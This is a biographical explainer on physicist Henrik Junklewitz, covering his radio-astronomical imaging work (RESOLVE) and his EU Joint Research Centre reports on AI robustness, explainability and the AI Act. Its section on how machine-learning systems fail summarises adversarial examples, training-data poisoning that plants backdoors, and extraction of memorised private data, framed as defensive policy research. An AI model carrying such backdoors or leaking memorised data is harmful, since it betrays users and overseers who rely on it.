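# Henrik Junklewitz: from radio-astronomical imaging to AI trustworthiness at the EU Joint Research Centre

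## Who is Henrik Junklewitz and how did he reach the European Commission?

Henrik Junklewitz is a German physicist who began his career making images from radio-telescope data and then moved to the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, to work on machine learning. There he has worked mainly on the robustness, explainability and cybersecurity of AI. A robust system keeps working correctly when its inputs or conditions change, whether by accident or by attack. People can understand why an explainable system produced its output.

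The EU's AI Act has since made robustness a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, along with accuracy and cybersecurity. Junklewitz has been one of the people at the Commission working out what these requirements mean for neural networks, most directly in a 2023 report on the cybersecurity requirement. In EU AI policy, his name appears mostly in the author lists of such reports, usually with those of Ronan Hamon and Ignacio Sanchez.

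### Munich, Garching and Bonn

Junklewitz started studying physics at the Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität (LMU) in Munich in 2003 and spent 2006–07 at the Université Paris-Sud in Orsay on an Erasmus exchange. He has given 2010 as the date of his diploma, then the standard first degree in German physics, but the European Science-Media Hub's *Scientist*, a short undated biography on a European Parliament site for science journalism, gives 2009. He may have finished the work in 2009 and received the certificate in 2010, but this is a guess.

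Torsten Enßlin of the Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics in Garching, near Munich, supervised Junklewitz's diploma work and later his doctorate. The diploma work dealt with the statistical traces that cosmic magnetic fields leave in polarised radio emission, and the two published a paper on it in 2011. They were still writing papers together in 2018. Enßlin is a main figure behind information field theory, which applies Bayesian inference to quantities that vary continuously over space, such as the brightness of the sky. Bayesian inference combines prior assumptions with data to get a probability distribution for an unknown, rather than only a single best value.

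Junklewitz began his doctoral work at the institute in 2010, with Michael Bell as second adviser. He credited Bell with teaching him basically everything he knew about good computing. In 2011 he ran the exercise classes for an LMU course on information theory and signal reconstruction, and gave a public talk in Weilach, a Bavarian village with a station of the European radio telescope LOFAR.

Even before he moved into AI policy, Junklewitz worked more on inference methods than on observing galaxies. In 2010 and 2011 he gave conference talks in Riccione, Bern and Pushchino on the statistics of magnetic fields. From 2012 on, most of his talks were about methods for turning telescope data into images, and in 2013 he presented the Bayesian approach at a specialist imaging meeting in Port Alfred, South Africa. By the end of his doctorate he was an author of eight papers, three of them as first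 author. One described NIFTY, a Python library for signal inference, and another introduced RESOLVE, the imaging algorithm for extended radio sources that forms the core of his astronomical work.

LMU awarded him the doctorate in 2014. He had started a postdoctoral post at the Argelander-Institut für Astronomie in Bonn in February of that year. According to the European Science-Media Hub, he worked there on statistical inference, machine learning and imaging for astrophysics. This suggests he used machine learning before he left astronomy, though the biography dates from his time at the JRC, when there was good reason to mention it.

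### The move to the JRC

The biography gives no start date for the JRC job or reason for the change of field. Papers narrow the start date to a period of about two years.

*fastRESOLVE* (Greiner, Vacca and colleagues, May 2016) presents a faster version of the imaging algorithm and lists Junklewitz as a co-author with a Bonn address. He was apparently still planning work in astronomy, because the paper announces a further method by him, "in preparation", under the working title pointRESOLVE. In March 2018 he was a co-author of *Radio Imaging with Information Field Theory* (Arras, Knollmüller and colleagues, 2018), which gives addresses in Garching or Munich for his three co-authors but none for him. He had probably left Bonn by then, but the missing address is weak evidence for anything more.

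Junklewitz joined the JRC after the Bonn paper of May 2016 and no later than 23 May 2018, when he gave a short talk at the JRC's first internal workshop on AI, held at its site in Ispra, northern Italy. *Artificial Intelligence at the JRC*, by Anderberg, Asturiol and colleagues, collects the workshop contributions, including a one-page sheet by Junklewitz with no co-author. A start in 2017 or early 2018 fits best. His reasons for moving are a matter of speculation.

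His topic at the workshop was machine learning for police work, not AI regulation. He was trying to draw leads for investigators from large, unordered collections of digital evidence such as audio, images, text and fingerprints. Such material isn't labelled in advance, so he used clustering and other forms of unsupervised learning, which look for structure without needing labels. Drawing on his Bayesian training, he planned to explore "deep generative Bayesian and hierarchical models" and to test variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress data into a few numbers and treat those numbers as uncertain.

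A year later he reported on a narrower version of the problem, with his JRC colleagues Pasquale Ferrara and Laurent Beslay. Their sheet appears in the proceedings of the second workshop, held in July 2019, by Nativi, Anastasakis and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence at the JRC*. Investigators of online child abuse want to know which videos came from the same camera or microphone, much as ballistics experts match bullets to a gun. Two things make this hard:

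- The investigators do not know in advance how many devices there are. The team fitted mixture models, which treat the data as a blend of several groups, and used a statistical test to choose the number of groups.
- Each recording is described by a very large number of values. The team cut these down by sampling only some of them and by compressing the data with autoencoders.

By that time he had also turned to the weaknesses of AI itself. In December 2018 the JRC had published a broad survey, *Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective*. Its editor, Craglia (2018), named Junklewitz and Sanchez among the main contributors "from the JRC", which confirms that Junklewitz worked there at the time. The JRC's catalogue lists both men among the survey's twenty authors. The survey has a chapter on cybersecurity, which includes a section on the robustness of AI algorithms against malicious action.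 Given what the two men published afterwards, they are the obvious candidates to have written it, but the acknowledgements do not list who wrote each part.

The proceedings of the 2019 workshop contain a second sheet by Junklewitz, this time with Hamon, Sanchez and Igor Nai Fovino, titled "How can AI be fooled?". It covers how attackers can make a model go wrong and what follows when nobody can explain the model's output, the two themes of his later work. The printed sheet cites a Commission white paper of February 2020, so Junklewitz and his co-authors must have revised it after the talk. It is therefore more reliable evidence of the team's programme in early 2020 than of what they said at the workshop.

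Junklewitz may have shifted from forensics in response to demand from the institution. Participants in the 2018 workshop had concluded that the JRC needed an AI research agenda covering problems such as transparency, robustness and accountability as well as applications, and the Commission was drawing up its AI strategy in the same months. This explanation is better documented than any private motive, although neither set of proceedings connects the demand to Junklewitz in particular. In 2020 he published a report on robustness and explainability with Hamon and Sanchez, and co-authored a wider JRC report on cybersecurity with Nai Fovino, Barry and colleagues.

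It is unclear what Junklewitz's current title is and whether he still works in the Joint Research Centre's unit for Cybersecurity and Digital Technologies. The European Science-Media Hub calls him a "scientific project officer for machine learning", but that biography, which accompanies an interview he gave about AI and art, is undated and so is not evidence of his position in 2026. The agenda of a Brussels event on 4 June 2026, in the JRC's *AI and Cybersecurity for a Trustworthy Digital Europe* (2026), lists Nai Fovino as head of the unit. Junklewitz's absence from the agenda means little, because it lists only speakers, most of them directors, presidents and politicians.

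### What the JRC does, and why its reports carry a disclaimer

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is a department of the Commission that supplies scientific evidence to the people who draft laws, but does not draft them itself. In its 2020 leaflet *Germany and its collaboration with the European Commission's science and knowledge service*, the JRC put its staff at 2,800 and described itself as independent of national, commercial and stakeholder interests. According to the JRC's description of itself, it has its headquarters in Brussels and research sites in Geel, Ispra, Karlsruhe, Petten and Seville, and the EU's research budget pays for most of its work.

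A scientific project officer at the JRC can combine research with technical advice, although the title sounds administrative. Junklewitz's colleague José Luis Hernández Ramos, a cybersecurity specialist, held the same title, according to his University of Murcia CV. Between 2018 and 2023, according to his profile there, he worked on a cybersecurity taxonomy that later entered the EU's official vocabulary, an atlas of European cybersecurity expertise, and technical analyses for policy and standards, some of them with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Officers' duties vary, but Junklewitz's publications show a similar mix of research and technical advice.

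Every Joint Research Centre (JRC) report discussed here opens with a similar disclaimer. In the 2018 survey it reads, "The scientific output expressed does not imply a policy position of the European Commission." A newer version in *JRC Essentials* is a little softer, stating that the contents "do not necessarily reflect the position or opinion of the European Commission". Under both versions, the Commission takes no responsibility for how others use the publication.

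The notices include no justification, but their purpose is clear. The Commission proposes EU laws and helps enforce them. Without the disclaimer, if a JRC researcher wrote that a certain technique is enough to secure a neural network, a company could present the report to a regulator as the official reading of the law. The notice also lets researchers call a requirement hard to meet without appearing to announce a change in the Commission's position. A report by Junklewitz is therefore good evidence of what the Commission's scientists told policymakers, but it isn't evidence of what the Commission decided.

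### The AI Act and its standards

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came into force in August 2024 and sets duties for AI systems and models according to risk. Providers of high-risk systems, such as some of those that employers use to select job applicants, must achieve an appropriate level of robustness and cybersecurity. The Act leaves most of the engineering detail to harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the Commission requests from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The two bodies set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in 2021, and the work has been slow. Hallensleben (2026), in *Standards as a pathway to AI Act compliance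 and beyond*, counted more than 1,000 experts at national level and put most of the public consultations between November 2025 and May 2026. He placed a question mark beside August 2026, the deadline for the high-risk requirements. The draft closest to Junklewitz's own field, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity for AI systems, reached public consultation only on 7 May 2026. Publication is planned for January 2027, but the standard will give no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

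### Ronan Hamon and Ignacio Sanchez

Like Junklewitz, Hamon has a doctorate in physics and came to AI security from analysing difficult data. According to a biography published by the International Digital Security Forum, he earned an engineering degree in applied mathematics from INSA Toulouse in 2012 and a doctorate from the École Normale Supérieure de Lyon in 2015. His thesis on transport networks won the 2016 Abertis prize. He then worked on computer vision, audio processing and underwater acoustics at Aix-Marseille University and NATO's marine research centre in La Spezia, before becoming a scientific project officer at the JRC in Ispra. His stated interests are nearly the same as Junklewitz's (robustness, security and explainability), but also include automated driving.

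Sanchez, whom the JRC catalogue lists as Jose Ignacio Sanchez Martin, brought experience in attacking systems. *Ignacio Sanchez*, an online list of his publications, includes papers from 2014 and 2015 on intercepting encrypted calls made with DECT, the common cordless phone standard, and on using the characteristics of a phone's radio signal to detect whether it is faking its identity. It also includes a 2014 entry on measuring password strength. He was still working on that subject at the JRC's 2018 workshop, where Anderberg and colleagues describe him, Javier Galbally and Iwen Coisel combining several imperfect measures of password strength so that each makes up for the weaknesses of the others. Less biographical information is available about him than about the other two, and these publications give neither his degree nor his exact title at the JRC.

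## What did he contribute to radio astronomy?

Junklewitz's main contribution is RESOLVE, an imaging algorithm for extended sources that also estimates the uncertainty of each pixel. He developed it in Garching with Bell, Enßlin and Marco Selig. He also extended it to observations at many frequencies, worked on the software library it runs on, and, with Enßlin, devised a test for twisted magnetic fields. Most of this work was proof of concept, and mostly other people made RESOLVE work on real observations.

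### The imaging problem

A wider dish resolves finer detail, but nobody can build one many kilometres across, so radio astronomers link smaller dishes into an interferometer. Each pair of dishes measures one component of the sky's Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The farther apart the two dishes are, the finer the wave they measure.

If an array measured every wave without noise, a computer could add the waves up and recover the sky exactly, but real arrays miss some of them. Any pattern made only of unmeasured waves could be present in the sky without changing the data, so infinitely many images fit the same observation. Setting the missing waves to zero gives what astronomers call the dirty image, in which ripples surround every bright source.

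Junklewitz (2014), in *Statistical Inference In Radio Astronomy*, his doctoral thesis, writes the measurement as

d = R(s) + n

where s is the true signal, R the response of the instrument, n the noise and d the data. For an interferometer, R takes the Fourier transform and discards most of it, so nobody can simply run it backwards. Bayes' theorem gives a probability for each possible sky instead:

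P(s|d) = P(d|s) × P(s) / P(d)

The prior, P(s), is the probability of a particular sky before the observation. The likelihood, P(d|s), is the probability of getting these data if that sky were the true one. Multiplying the two and dividing by P(d), so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the posterior, P(s|d), which is the probability of that sky given the data.

In the simplest case, the sky has one pixel, which the telescope measures directly. Suppose the prior has mean zero and variance 4, the noise has variance 1, and the measured value is 5. If both distributions are Gaussian (bell-shaped), the best estimate is 5 × 4/(4 + 1) = 4, with a variance of (4 × 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.8. More noise gives the measurement less weight relative to the prior, so if the noise variance rises to 4, the estimate falls to 5 × 4/(4 + 4) = 2.5, closer to the prior mean, and its variance grows to 2.

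Information field theory extends this from one pixel to a continuous sky. The prior variance becomes a covariance, which describes how strongly the brightness at any two points varies together. Enßlin and his colleagues took many of the theory's methods from statistical and quantum field theory. Junklewitz used the theory's concepts and notation but not its perturbative methods, which required too much computing. Those methods approach a hard problem through a series of corrections to an easy one.

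### How RESOLVE works

The standard imaging algorithm in radio astronomy is CLEAN, which Jan Högbom published in 1974. It treats the sky as a collection of points. It finds the brightest peak in the dirty image, subtracts part of the ripple pattern that a point source there would cause, stores the point and repeats the process. When the remaining peaks fall below a threshold, it blurs the stored points to a sensible resolution.

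CLEAN models the sky as a set of points, so it works very well for compact sources and less well for diffuse clouds. Multi-scale CLEAN subtracts blobs of several sizes, but the user has to choose the sizes. No one knew how to carry the measurement errors through CLEAN to the finished image.

*RESOLVE* (Junklewitz, Bell and colleagues, 2013) models extended sources instead of points. It assumes that brightness at one place is related to brightness nearby, is never negative, and can vary by orders of magnitude across an image. A log-normal model, in which the brightness is I = e^s and s follows a Gaussian distribution, meets the last two assumptions. For example, s = −3 gives a brightness of about 0.05 and s = 7 gives about 1,100, but no value of s gives a negative brightness.

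The first assumption is harder to use, because nobody knows in advance how the brightness of a particular source is correlated. The team assumed only that, before the observation, the correlation depends on distance and not on position or direction. A single curve, the power spectrum, then describes how much structure there is at each scale. RESOLVE learns this curve from the same data as the image:

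1. It starts with a uniform image and a generic power spectrum.
2. Holding the power spectrum fixed, it searches for the most probable image. This means minimising ½(d − Re^s)†N⁻¹(d − Re^s) + ½s†S⁻¹s, where N is the covariance of the noise and S that of the signal. The first term penalises a poor fit to the data, and the second penalises values of s that the prior makes improbable.
3. It estimates how sharply the probability falls away around that image. A sharp peak means little uncertainty.
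4. It updates the power spectrum from the new image, adding the uncertainty to make up for structure that the noise has hidden.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the result settles, which took 6 rounds in a low-noise test and 80 in a high-noise one.

The result is an image, a power spectrum and an approximate uncertainty map. If m is the most probable value of s at a pixel and D is its variance, the brightness there is e^m ± e^m√(e^D − 1). A variance of 0.04, for example, means an error of about 20%.

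The exponential also helps to fill the gaps. In a purely Gaussian model of this kind, the waves are independent, so an unmeasured wave stays at its prior value of zero. Taking the exponential mixes the waves, so the measured ones constrain their unmeasured neighbours. RESOLVE can recover some detail finer than the array's nominal resolution, though this detail depends more heavily on the model.

RESOLVE also sets the weight of each measurement, which CLEAN leaves to the user. In the Gaussian approximation, the weight at each scale is 1/(1 + noise power/signal power), which is the factor of 0.8 or 0.5 in the one-pixel example. Daniel Briggs proposed weights of the same form in 1995, but astronomers usually set the signal term by hand. RESOLVE estimates it from the power spectrum.

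### The tests

The team simulated a 20-minute observation at 1 GHz with the Very Large Array (VLA) in New Mexico. The simulation produced 42,120 measurements for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, with large gaps in coverage. They compared RESOLVE with multi-scale CLEAN under three standard weightings, and with the maximum entropy method, which favours smooth images that fit the data. They calculated the error by dividing the summed squared differences from the true sky by the summed squares of the true sky and taking the square root, so a perfect image scores 0.

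| Method | Error with low noise |
|---|---|
| RESOLVE | 0.12 |
| Multi-scale CLEAN, uniform weighting | 0.67 |
| Multi-scale CLEAN, robust weighting | 0.69 |
| Maximum entropy method | 1.07 |
| Multi-scale CLEAN, natural weighting | 1.46 |

With high noise, RESOLVE's error rose to 0.3. The team ran the other methods only on the low-noise data.

The margin is large, but the test favoured RESOLVE because the team had drawn the true sky from the same log-normal distribution that the algorithm assumes. The maximum entropy method and naturally weighted CLEAN had the two worst scores, both worse than the 1 that a blank image would get on this measure. CLEAN probably scored so badly mainly because natural weighting greatly overestimated the overall brightness. Junklewitz and colleagues acknowledged that this weighting is a poor choice for extended sources, and that their maximum entropy program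 was still somewhat experimental. When they later switched to another program, RESOLVE still did better. The fairest comparison in the table is between the scores of 0.12 and 0.67.

In another test, they simulated an observation using a CLEAN image of a real galaxy cluster, Abell 2256, as the true sky. Unlike the earlier test sky, this image did not have the log-normal assumption built into it. They described the accuracy as comparable but gave no figure.

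The uncertainty map was less accurate than the image. About 40% of the true values lay within one standard deviation of the estimate and 70% within two, whereas Gaussian errors would give 68% and 95%. Both figures are consistent with error bars about half as wide as they should be. The team considered this reasonable for an approximation, and the map correctly showed which regions were least certain. But an astronomer who used it to decide whether a faint feature was real would be overconfident.

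### Real data and computing cost

In his thesis, Junklewitz also made a first attempt to use RESOLVE on real data, a VLA observation of the galaxy cluster Abell 2256 at 1.369 GHz. The cluster has a radio halo, a faint glow around its centre. In 2006, Tracy Clarke and Enßlin had used the same data to measure the halo's total brightness at 103.4 ± 1.1 millijanskys (mJy, a unit of radio brightness). RESOLVE gave about 160 mJy. If that were right, the halo would be more than 50% brighter than previously measured, which could matter for theories of how halos form.

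"Currently, these are only preliminary results," Junklewitz wrote, and he asked for more solid ones before anyone drew the conclusion. The calculation of the uncertainty and the power spectrum was unstable on real data, so he showed the image from the first round, before RESOLVE had estimated any correlations from the data. The new figure also has no error bar, so it can hardly count as a measurement of the halo, though it does justify re-examining it.

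Slow computation was the other obstacle. Even the small simulated images took a couple of hours with low noise and a couple of days with high noise on a machine using up to eight processors, and modern observations can contain millions of measurements.

At the end of his thesis, Junklewitz accepted that more exact methods bring more complicated mathematics and, usually worse, more computing, but argued that "computational costs or numerical complexity should not hinder new developments in data analysis". He saw his algorithms as high-fidelity methods, worth using when a scientific question needs the accuracy. That is a good defence of a first version, but it doesn't help an astronomer who has to process a large survey.

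fastRESOLVE was a more practical answer. The original algorithm had to go back to the irregularly spaced measurements each time it tried a new image. Greiner and colleagues, with Junklewitz as third author, put the data onto a regular grid once, at the start, at the price of a small loss of information. On about 750,000 measurements, the time needed to compare one image with the data fell from 11.9 seconds to 0.052. The whole algorithm became roughly 100 times faster.

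It was still slower than CLEAN. An image of the radio galaxy at the centre of another cluster, Abell 2199, took 3 hours and 22 minutes on one processor core, compared with about 30 minutes of interactive work with multi-scale CLEAN. Looser stopping rules cut this to 50 minutes without changing the image much. The uncertainty map took another four hours on two cores.

According to the paper, this was the first published image from real data by any version of RESOLVE. The bright parts were sharper than in the CLEAN images, and the total brightness agreed within the error bars, at 162 mJy (+20/−15) against 174 mJy for uniformly weighted CLEAN over the same area. But fastRESOLVE was less accurate than the original RESOLVE in simulated tests. Its worst result, from an observation at 1.665 GHz, showed emission in empty sky and a false ring around the galaxy's nucleus. Greiner and colleagues suspected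 poor calibration and conceded that their algorithm was more sensitive to it than CLEAN.

### Many frequencies and NIFTY

The brightness of many radio sources changes with frequency roughly as a power law, and the exponent, or spectral index, gives information about the physics of the source. Astronomers often made a separate image at each frequency and then fitted the exponent pixel by pixel. In his thesis, Junklewitz treated the spectral index as a second unknown map, alongside brightness, with its own correlations. His algorithm uses the data from all frequencies at once and alternates between the two maps, improving one while holding the other fixed.

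He tested it on simulated VLA data in 20 channels spread over 2 GHz. In the brightest parts of the source, RESOLVE's error in the spectral index was 0.32, compared with 0.48 for the pixel-by-pixel fit and 1.84 for a multi-frequency version of CLEAN. When he included fainter regions, the pixel-by-pixel fit failed, while RESOLVE's error barely changed. Its advantage is thus mainly in faint emission, where the correlations make up for weak data. The error bars were again unreliable in the faint regions. Only about 20% of the true values across the whole image lay within one standard deviation, compared with 60% in the bright regions.

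All of these programs use the NIFTY library, which lets a researcher write an algorithm in terms of continuous fields and handles the conversion to pixels. Selig was the first author of the 2013 paper that introduced NIFTY, Bell the second and Junklewitz the third. The order suggests that Selig led the work, but it does not show who wrote which parts of the code.

### LITMUS, a test for twisted magnetic fields

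Magnetic helicity measures how much the lines of a magnetic field twist, like a corkscrew. Theories of how galaxies build up their fields predict helicity on small scales, so detecting it beyond the Sun would help test them. In *Imprints of magnetic power and helicity spectra on radio polarimetry statistics* (2010), Junklewitz and Enßlin proposed a simple way to look for it, which they called LITMUS.

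The test combines maps of the emission's polarisation, which depends on the magnetic field across the line of sight, with maps of the Faraday depth, which depends on the field along it. The Faraday depth measures how strongly magnetised gas rotates the polarisation of the emission on its way to the telescope. In an ideal helical field, the direction in which the Faraday depth changes fastest lines up with the polarisation.

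To check for this, an astronomer writes the polarisation at each pixel as a complex number P and the gradient of the Faraday depth as another, G. The angle of the gradient has to be doubled first, because a polarisation direction is like a line without an arrowhead and looks the same after half a turn. The astronomer then multiplies P by the complex conjugate of G and averages over the map:

- ⟨G*P⟩ > 0 if the field is helical
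- ⟨G*P⟩ = 0 if it is not

Junklewitz and Enßlin found the test by intuition, then derived it mathematically. For a Gaussian, statistically uniform field, the average is proportional to [∫ε_H(k)/k dk]², where ε_H(k) is the helical energy at each scale, so large scales count for more. Because the integral is squared, the test cannot distinguish a left-handed twist from a right-handed one. Opposite twists at different scales could also cancel in the integral.

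The more serious weakness is that Faraday depth also depends on electron density, which the derivation assumes is constant. Where the density varies, the gradient may trace clumps of gas rather than the magnetic field, and the alignment can disappear even if the field is helical. In *Probing magnetic helicity with synchrotron radiation and Faraday rotation* (2010), Oppermann, Junklewitz and colleagues applied LITMUS to increasingly complex simulated observations and to data from the Milky Way. Junklewitz later concluded that the test is limited to sources whose electron density is known. This rules out much of the interstellar gas that astronomers would most like to test.

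### What others made of RESOLVE

Junklewitz and his three co-authors developed the log-normal model with a learned power spectrum, wrote the first code and ran the first tests. He also contributed to the faster, more stable 2018 version by Arras and colleagues. He did not co-author the later work described here.

In 2013 Junklewitz and colleagues called the distinction between calibration and imaging somewhat artificial and named combining them as a long-term goal. Arras, Enßlin and others did this in 2019 with a single inference, so that uncertainty about the instrument carries through to the image. The false ring in the fastRESOLVE image shows why combining the two steps mattered.

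Another unfinished project involved Cygnus A, one of the brightest radio galaxies in the sky. In 2016 Greiner and colleagues announced a paper by Junklewitz that would use it to study RESOLVE's resolution. Arras and another team published a detailed comparison with CLEAN on Cygnus A in 2021. Using VLA data at four frequencies, they got sharper images with uncertainty estimates, though RESOLVE still needed more computing than CLEAN. In 2022 Łukasz Tychoniec and colleagues tried RESOLVE on data from ALMA, the large millimetre-wave array in Chile. In 2025 Jongseo Kim and colleagues published RESOLVE images of the ring and jet around the black hole in the galaxy M87, from observations that combined ALMA with telescopes on several continents.

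## What have he and his colleagues argued about robust and explainable AI?

Junklewitz and his colleagues have argued that machine-learning systems have weaknesses that ordinary software lacks, and that no known technique removes them. They conclude that regulators need tests suited to each use, good documentation and people who can overrule the machine. In 2020 they wanted developers to plan for explanations from the start, but by 2021 they doubted that anyone could explain some systems well enough to satisfy the law.

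Junklewitz did nearly all of this work with others, and the author lists do not show which ideas were his. The fullest statement in his own name is an interview about art.

### Definitions in the 2020 report

The main text is *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence*, by Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez, which the JRC published in January 2020. It grew out of the cybersecurity chapter in the JRC's 2018 survey of AI, which makes it even more likely that Junklewitz and Sanchez worked on that chapter. The three wrote it before the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when there was not yet a legal text to interpret.

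Robustness is in the title, but the technical chapter mostly discusses reliability, which is close to the usual policy meaning of robustness. Hamon and colleagues also used "robustness" in a narrower, mathematical sense. A model f is robust at an input x if small changes to x leave its output the same. In symbols:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where ε is the largest change that the tester considers. A malware detector, for example, should still flag a malicious file after someone has altered it slightly.

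An adversarial example is an input designed to make a trained model give a wrong output. Typically, it is an x′ very close to x for which the equation fails. The report illustrates this with a photograph of a school bus that a standard image classifier labels correctly. After a barely visible change to the pixels, the classifier gives a wrong label with high confidence.

Explainability is harder to define. Most AI researchers had built explanation methods without a formal definition of an explanation, although psychologists had worked on the question for decades. Hamon and colleagues treated it as part of transparency, which they divided into three levels:

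- Implementation: people know the model's operations and parameters.
- Specifications: people know its purpose, training data, training procedure and performance, so that they could rebuild it.
- Interpretability: people understand why it produces its outputs.

Even if a bank published every parameter of a neural network, no one might be able to explain why a particular customer was turned down. The team judged that AI systems in 2020 did not generally reach the level of interpretability.

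### How machine-learning systems fail

AI systems can fail without being attacked, as when a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. According to the accident report that Hamon and colleagues cite, the car's software alternately classified the pedestrian as a vehicle and as an unknown static object. It changed the classification to a bicycle 2.5 seconds before the impact, and placed the bicycle in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

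Attackers can also cause failures deliberately by poisoning the training data, either to make the model worse or to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour they can trigger later. Systems that keep learning from new data remain exposed to poisoning after release. A company that builds on somebody else's pretrained model also takes on any backdoor in it.

Adversarial examples can fool models that are already trained. Keeping the model secret gives only limited protection, because attackers can approximate it by studying its outputs, and an input that fools one model often fools another. Researchers had already made examples that still worked when the viewpoint and lighting changed, which is why the problem matters for cars. Most of the research concerned images, but similar attacks had worked on speech recognition and text summarisation.

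A model can also leak private data, because it may memorise individual records in training when it should learn only general patterns. Researchers have extracted credit card numbers from a text-completion model, for example. One defence is differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record, though too much noise makes the model inaccurate. In federated learning, each organisation keeps its data and shares only the model's parameters, but these can still reveal information about the data.

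The team found no complete defence against deliberate attacks either. Developers can clean the training data, train the model on known adversarial examples, or test it on images with added snow, fog and blur. But when researchers introduced a defence called distillation, others broke it, and a repaired version followed. Hamon and colleagues expected attackers and defenders to keep countering each other, as they have for decades in ordinary cybersecurity.

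Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, offers only a limited way out of the race. Nobody can list every malicious file that might exist, so a proof about a malware detector can cover only the neighbourhoods of known files. The methods available in 2020 also could not handle large networks. Junklewitz and his co-authors were right to treat verification as promising research and not as something a regulator could require.

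### What explanations can show

The two main ways to get an explanation are to choose a model simple enough for people to follow or to use a complex model and add a method that explains its outputs afterwards. Many of these added methods query the complex model repeatedly and train a simpler one to imitate it. The explanation then describes the simpler model, which may behave differently from the original. Hamon and colleagues warned that the output of such methods is uncertain and needs careful interpretation.

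They did not settle whether simple models have to be less accurate. Complex models often perform better, but a simple one with well-chosen inputs can sometimes compete.

A popular kind of explanation is the counterfactual, which describes what would have changed the result. In the report's example, a university's system refuses a scholarship to a student who would have received it with an average mark above 14 instead of 12.6. A class average in physics below 11 instead of 13 would also have been enough, given the student's mark in mathematics. The student can work towards a higher average but cannot change the classmates' marks. Neither counterfactual helps anyone judge whether the university's criteria are fair.

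An explanation also has to suit its audience. An engineer looking for a fault, a certification body and a rejected applicant need different explanations, and what AI researchers call an interpretation may not count as one in medicine or law.

In one passage the three went too far, writing that a sound explanation guarantees that the correlations a model has found are causal. An explanation can accurately show that a lending model relies on postcodes even if living at a certain postcode does not cause anyone to default. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) distinguish why a system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy.

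### The proposals for regulators

Hamon and colleagues made four proposals, including extending the impact assessments that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, requires for risky uses of personal data. Organisations would assess any automated system that could harm people's interests or rights, such as a machine that uses cameras to move around a public place. They also proposed that a person should supervise the system and make the final decision in critical settings with no safe technical solution.

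They also proposed standard methods for testing robustness, fitted to the context of use, because one pass mark would not work everywhere. Lowering a tumour detector's alarm threshold, for example, means that it misses fewer tumours but gives more healthy patients a false alarm, and the right balance depends on what the doctors will do next. They said testers should use data from other places and times than the training data, and include ambiguous cases as well as obvious ones. A single test before release isn't enough for a system that keeps learning, since it may behave very differently a few updates later, so the team raised the possibility of an expiry date for certificates.

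To raise awareness among developers, they suggested a public catalogue of known weaknesses, attack techniques and remedies. They modelled the proposal on ATT&CK, a similar catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE keeps for conventional hacking. They thought it necessary because most machine-learning specialists come from statistics and mathematical modelling, much as Junklewitz and Hamon did, and most know little about standard security practice.

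The fourth proposal was explainability by design. Developers would work out at the start what they would have to explain and to whom, especially when a system uses personal data or could harm fundamental rights. They would also document each stage of development and evaluation. This proposal was the vaguest of the four because the team did not say what counts as a sufficient explanation and left the link between technical methods and real explanations to future recommendations.

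Despite the report's disclaimer, at least one industry group read it as a preview of legislation. CECE, which represents European manufacturers of construction equipment, titled its news item *European Commission’s technical report hints on the future regulatory framework of AI*. It summarised the proposals without supporting or opposing them, and added that its own task forces were examining data issues and whether safety laws such as the Machinery Directive were suitable. Robustness, documentation and human oversight all became requirements in the AI Act, though the resemblance does not prove that the report had any influence.

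### When the law requires an explanation

The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. When such a decision is allowed, the person affected can usually contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Recital 71, part of the law's explanatory preamble, also mentions a right to an explanation. Legal scholars disagree about the extent of this right.

Junklewitz, Hamon and Sanchez wrote the 2021 paper "Impossible Explanations?" with the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Paul de Hert and other co-authors. It considers a hospital that uses AI on medical images of COVID-19 patients. They concluded that the complexity of current machine learning is hard to reconcile with the law, especially where an explanation has to make sense to a non-expert.

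In an example from the 2020 report, an explanation method highlights the part of a photograph that led a classifier to recognise a squirrel. The highlighted part is mostly the head, and anyone can judge whether that is sensible. Few patients could do the same with a highlighted patch of lung, and even a radiologist could not tell from the highlighting alone whether the model had detected the disease or something that happened to accompany it.

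*Bridging the gap between AI and explainability in the GDPR*, published by Hamon, Junklewitz and colleagues in February 2022, added a second case, credit scoring. They found limits here too, even with elementary models. A strict reading of the GDPR would leave two bad options, banning advanced systems that nobody can explain or tolerating systems that break the law. They proposed treating explanation as one safeguard among several. When the best available explanation isn't good enough, the organisation should disclose meaningful information from its impact assessment and show that the system respects principles such as fairness, accuracy and using no more data than necessary. People would keep the right to contest the decision.

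In *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (Panigutti, Hamon et al., 2023), Junklewitz and ten co-authors argued that the proposed Act would neither ban black-box systems nor require explanation techniques, and would instead rely on documentation, other forms of transparency and human oversight. They disagreed with some commentators, who thought the Act would force companies to replace opaque models with transparent ones. They illustrated their argument with software that monitors students during exams.

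Article 86 of the final Act gives people a right to explanation. According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), it applies to people seriously and adversely affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems. They are entitled to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This does not include the model's inner workings, so the 2023 reading largely holds.

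### Can people trust whoever gives the explanation?

A bank that turns down a loan application has little reason to help the applicant challenge the decision. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call this an adversarial context, in which the provider of an explanation knows that the recipient may use it against the provider. They contrast it with cooperative contexts, such as debugging, in which both sides want the most informative explanation.

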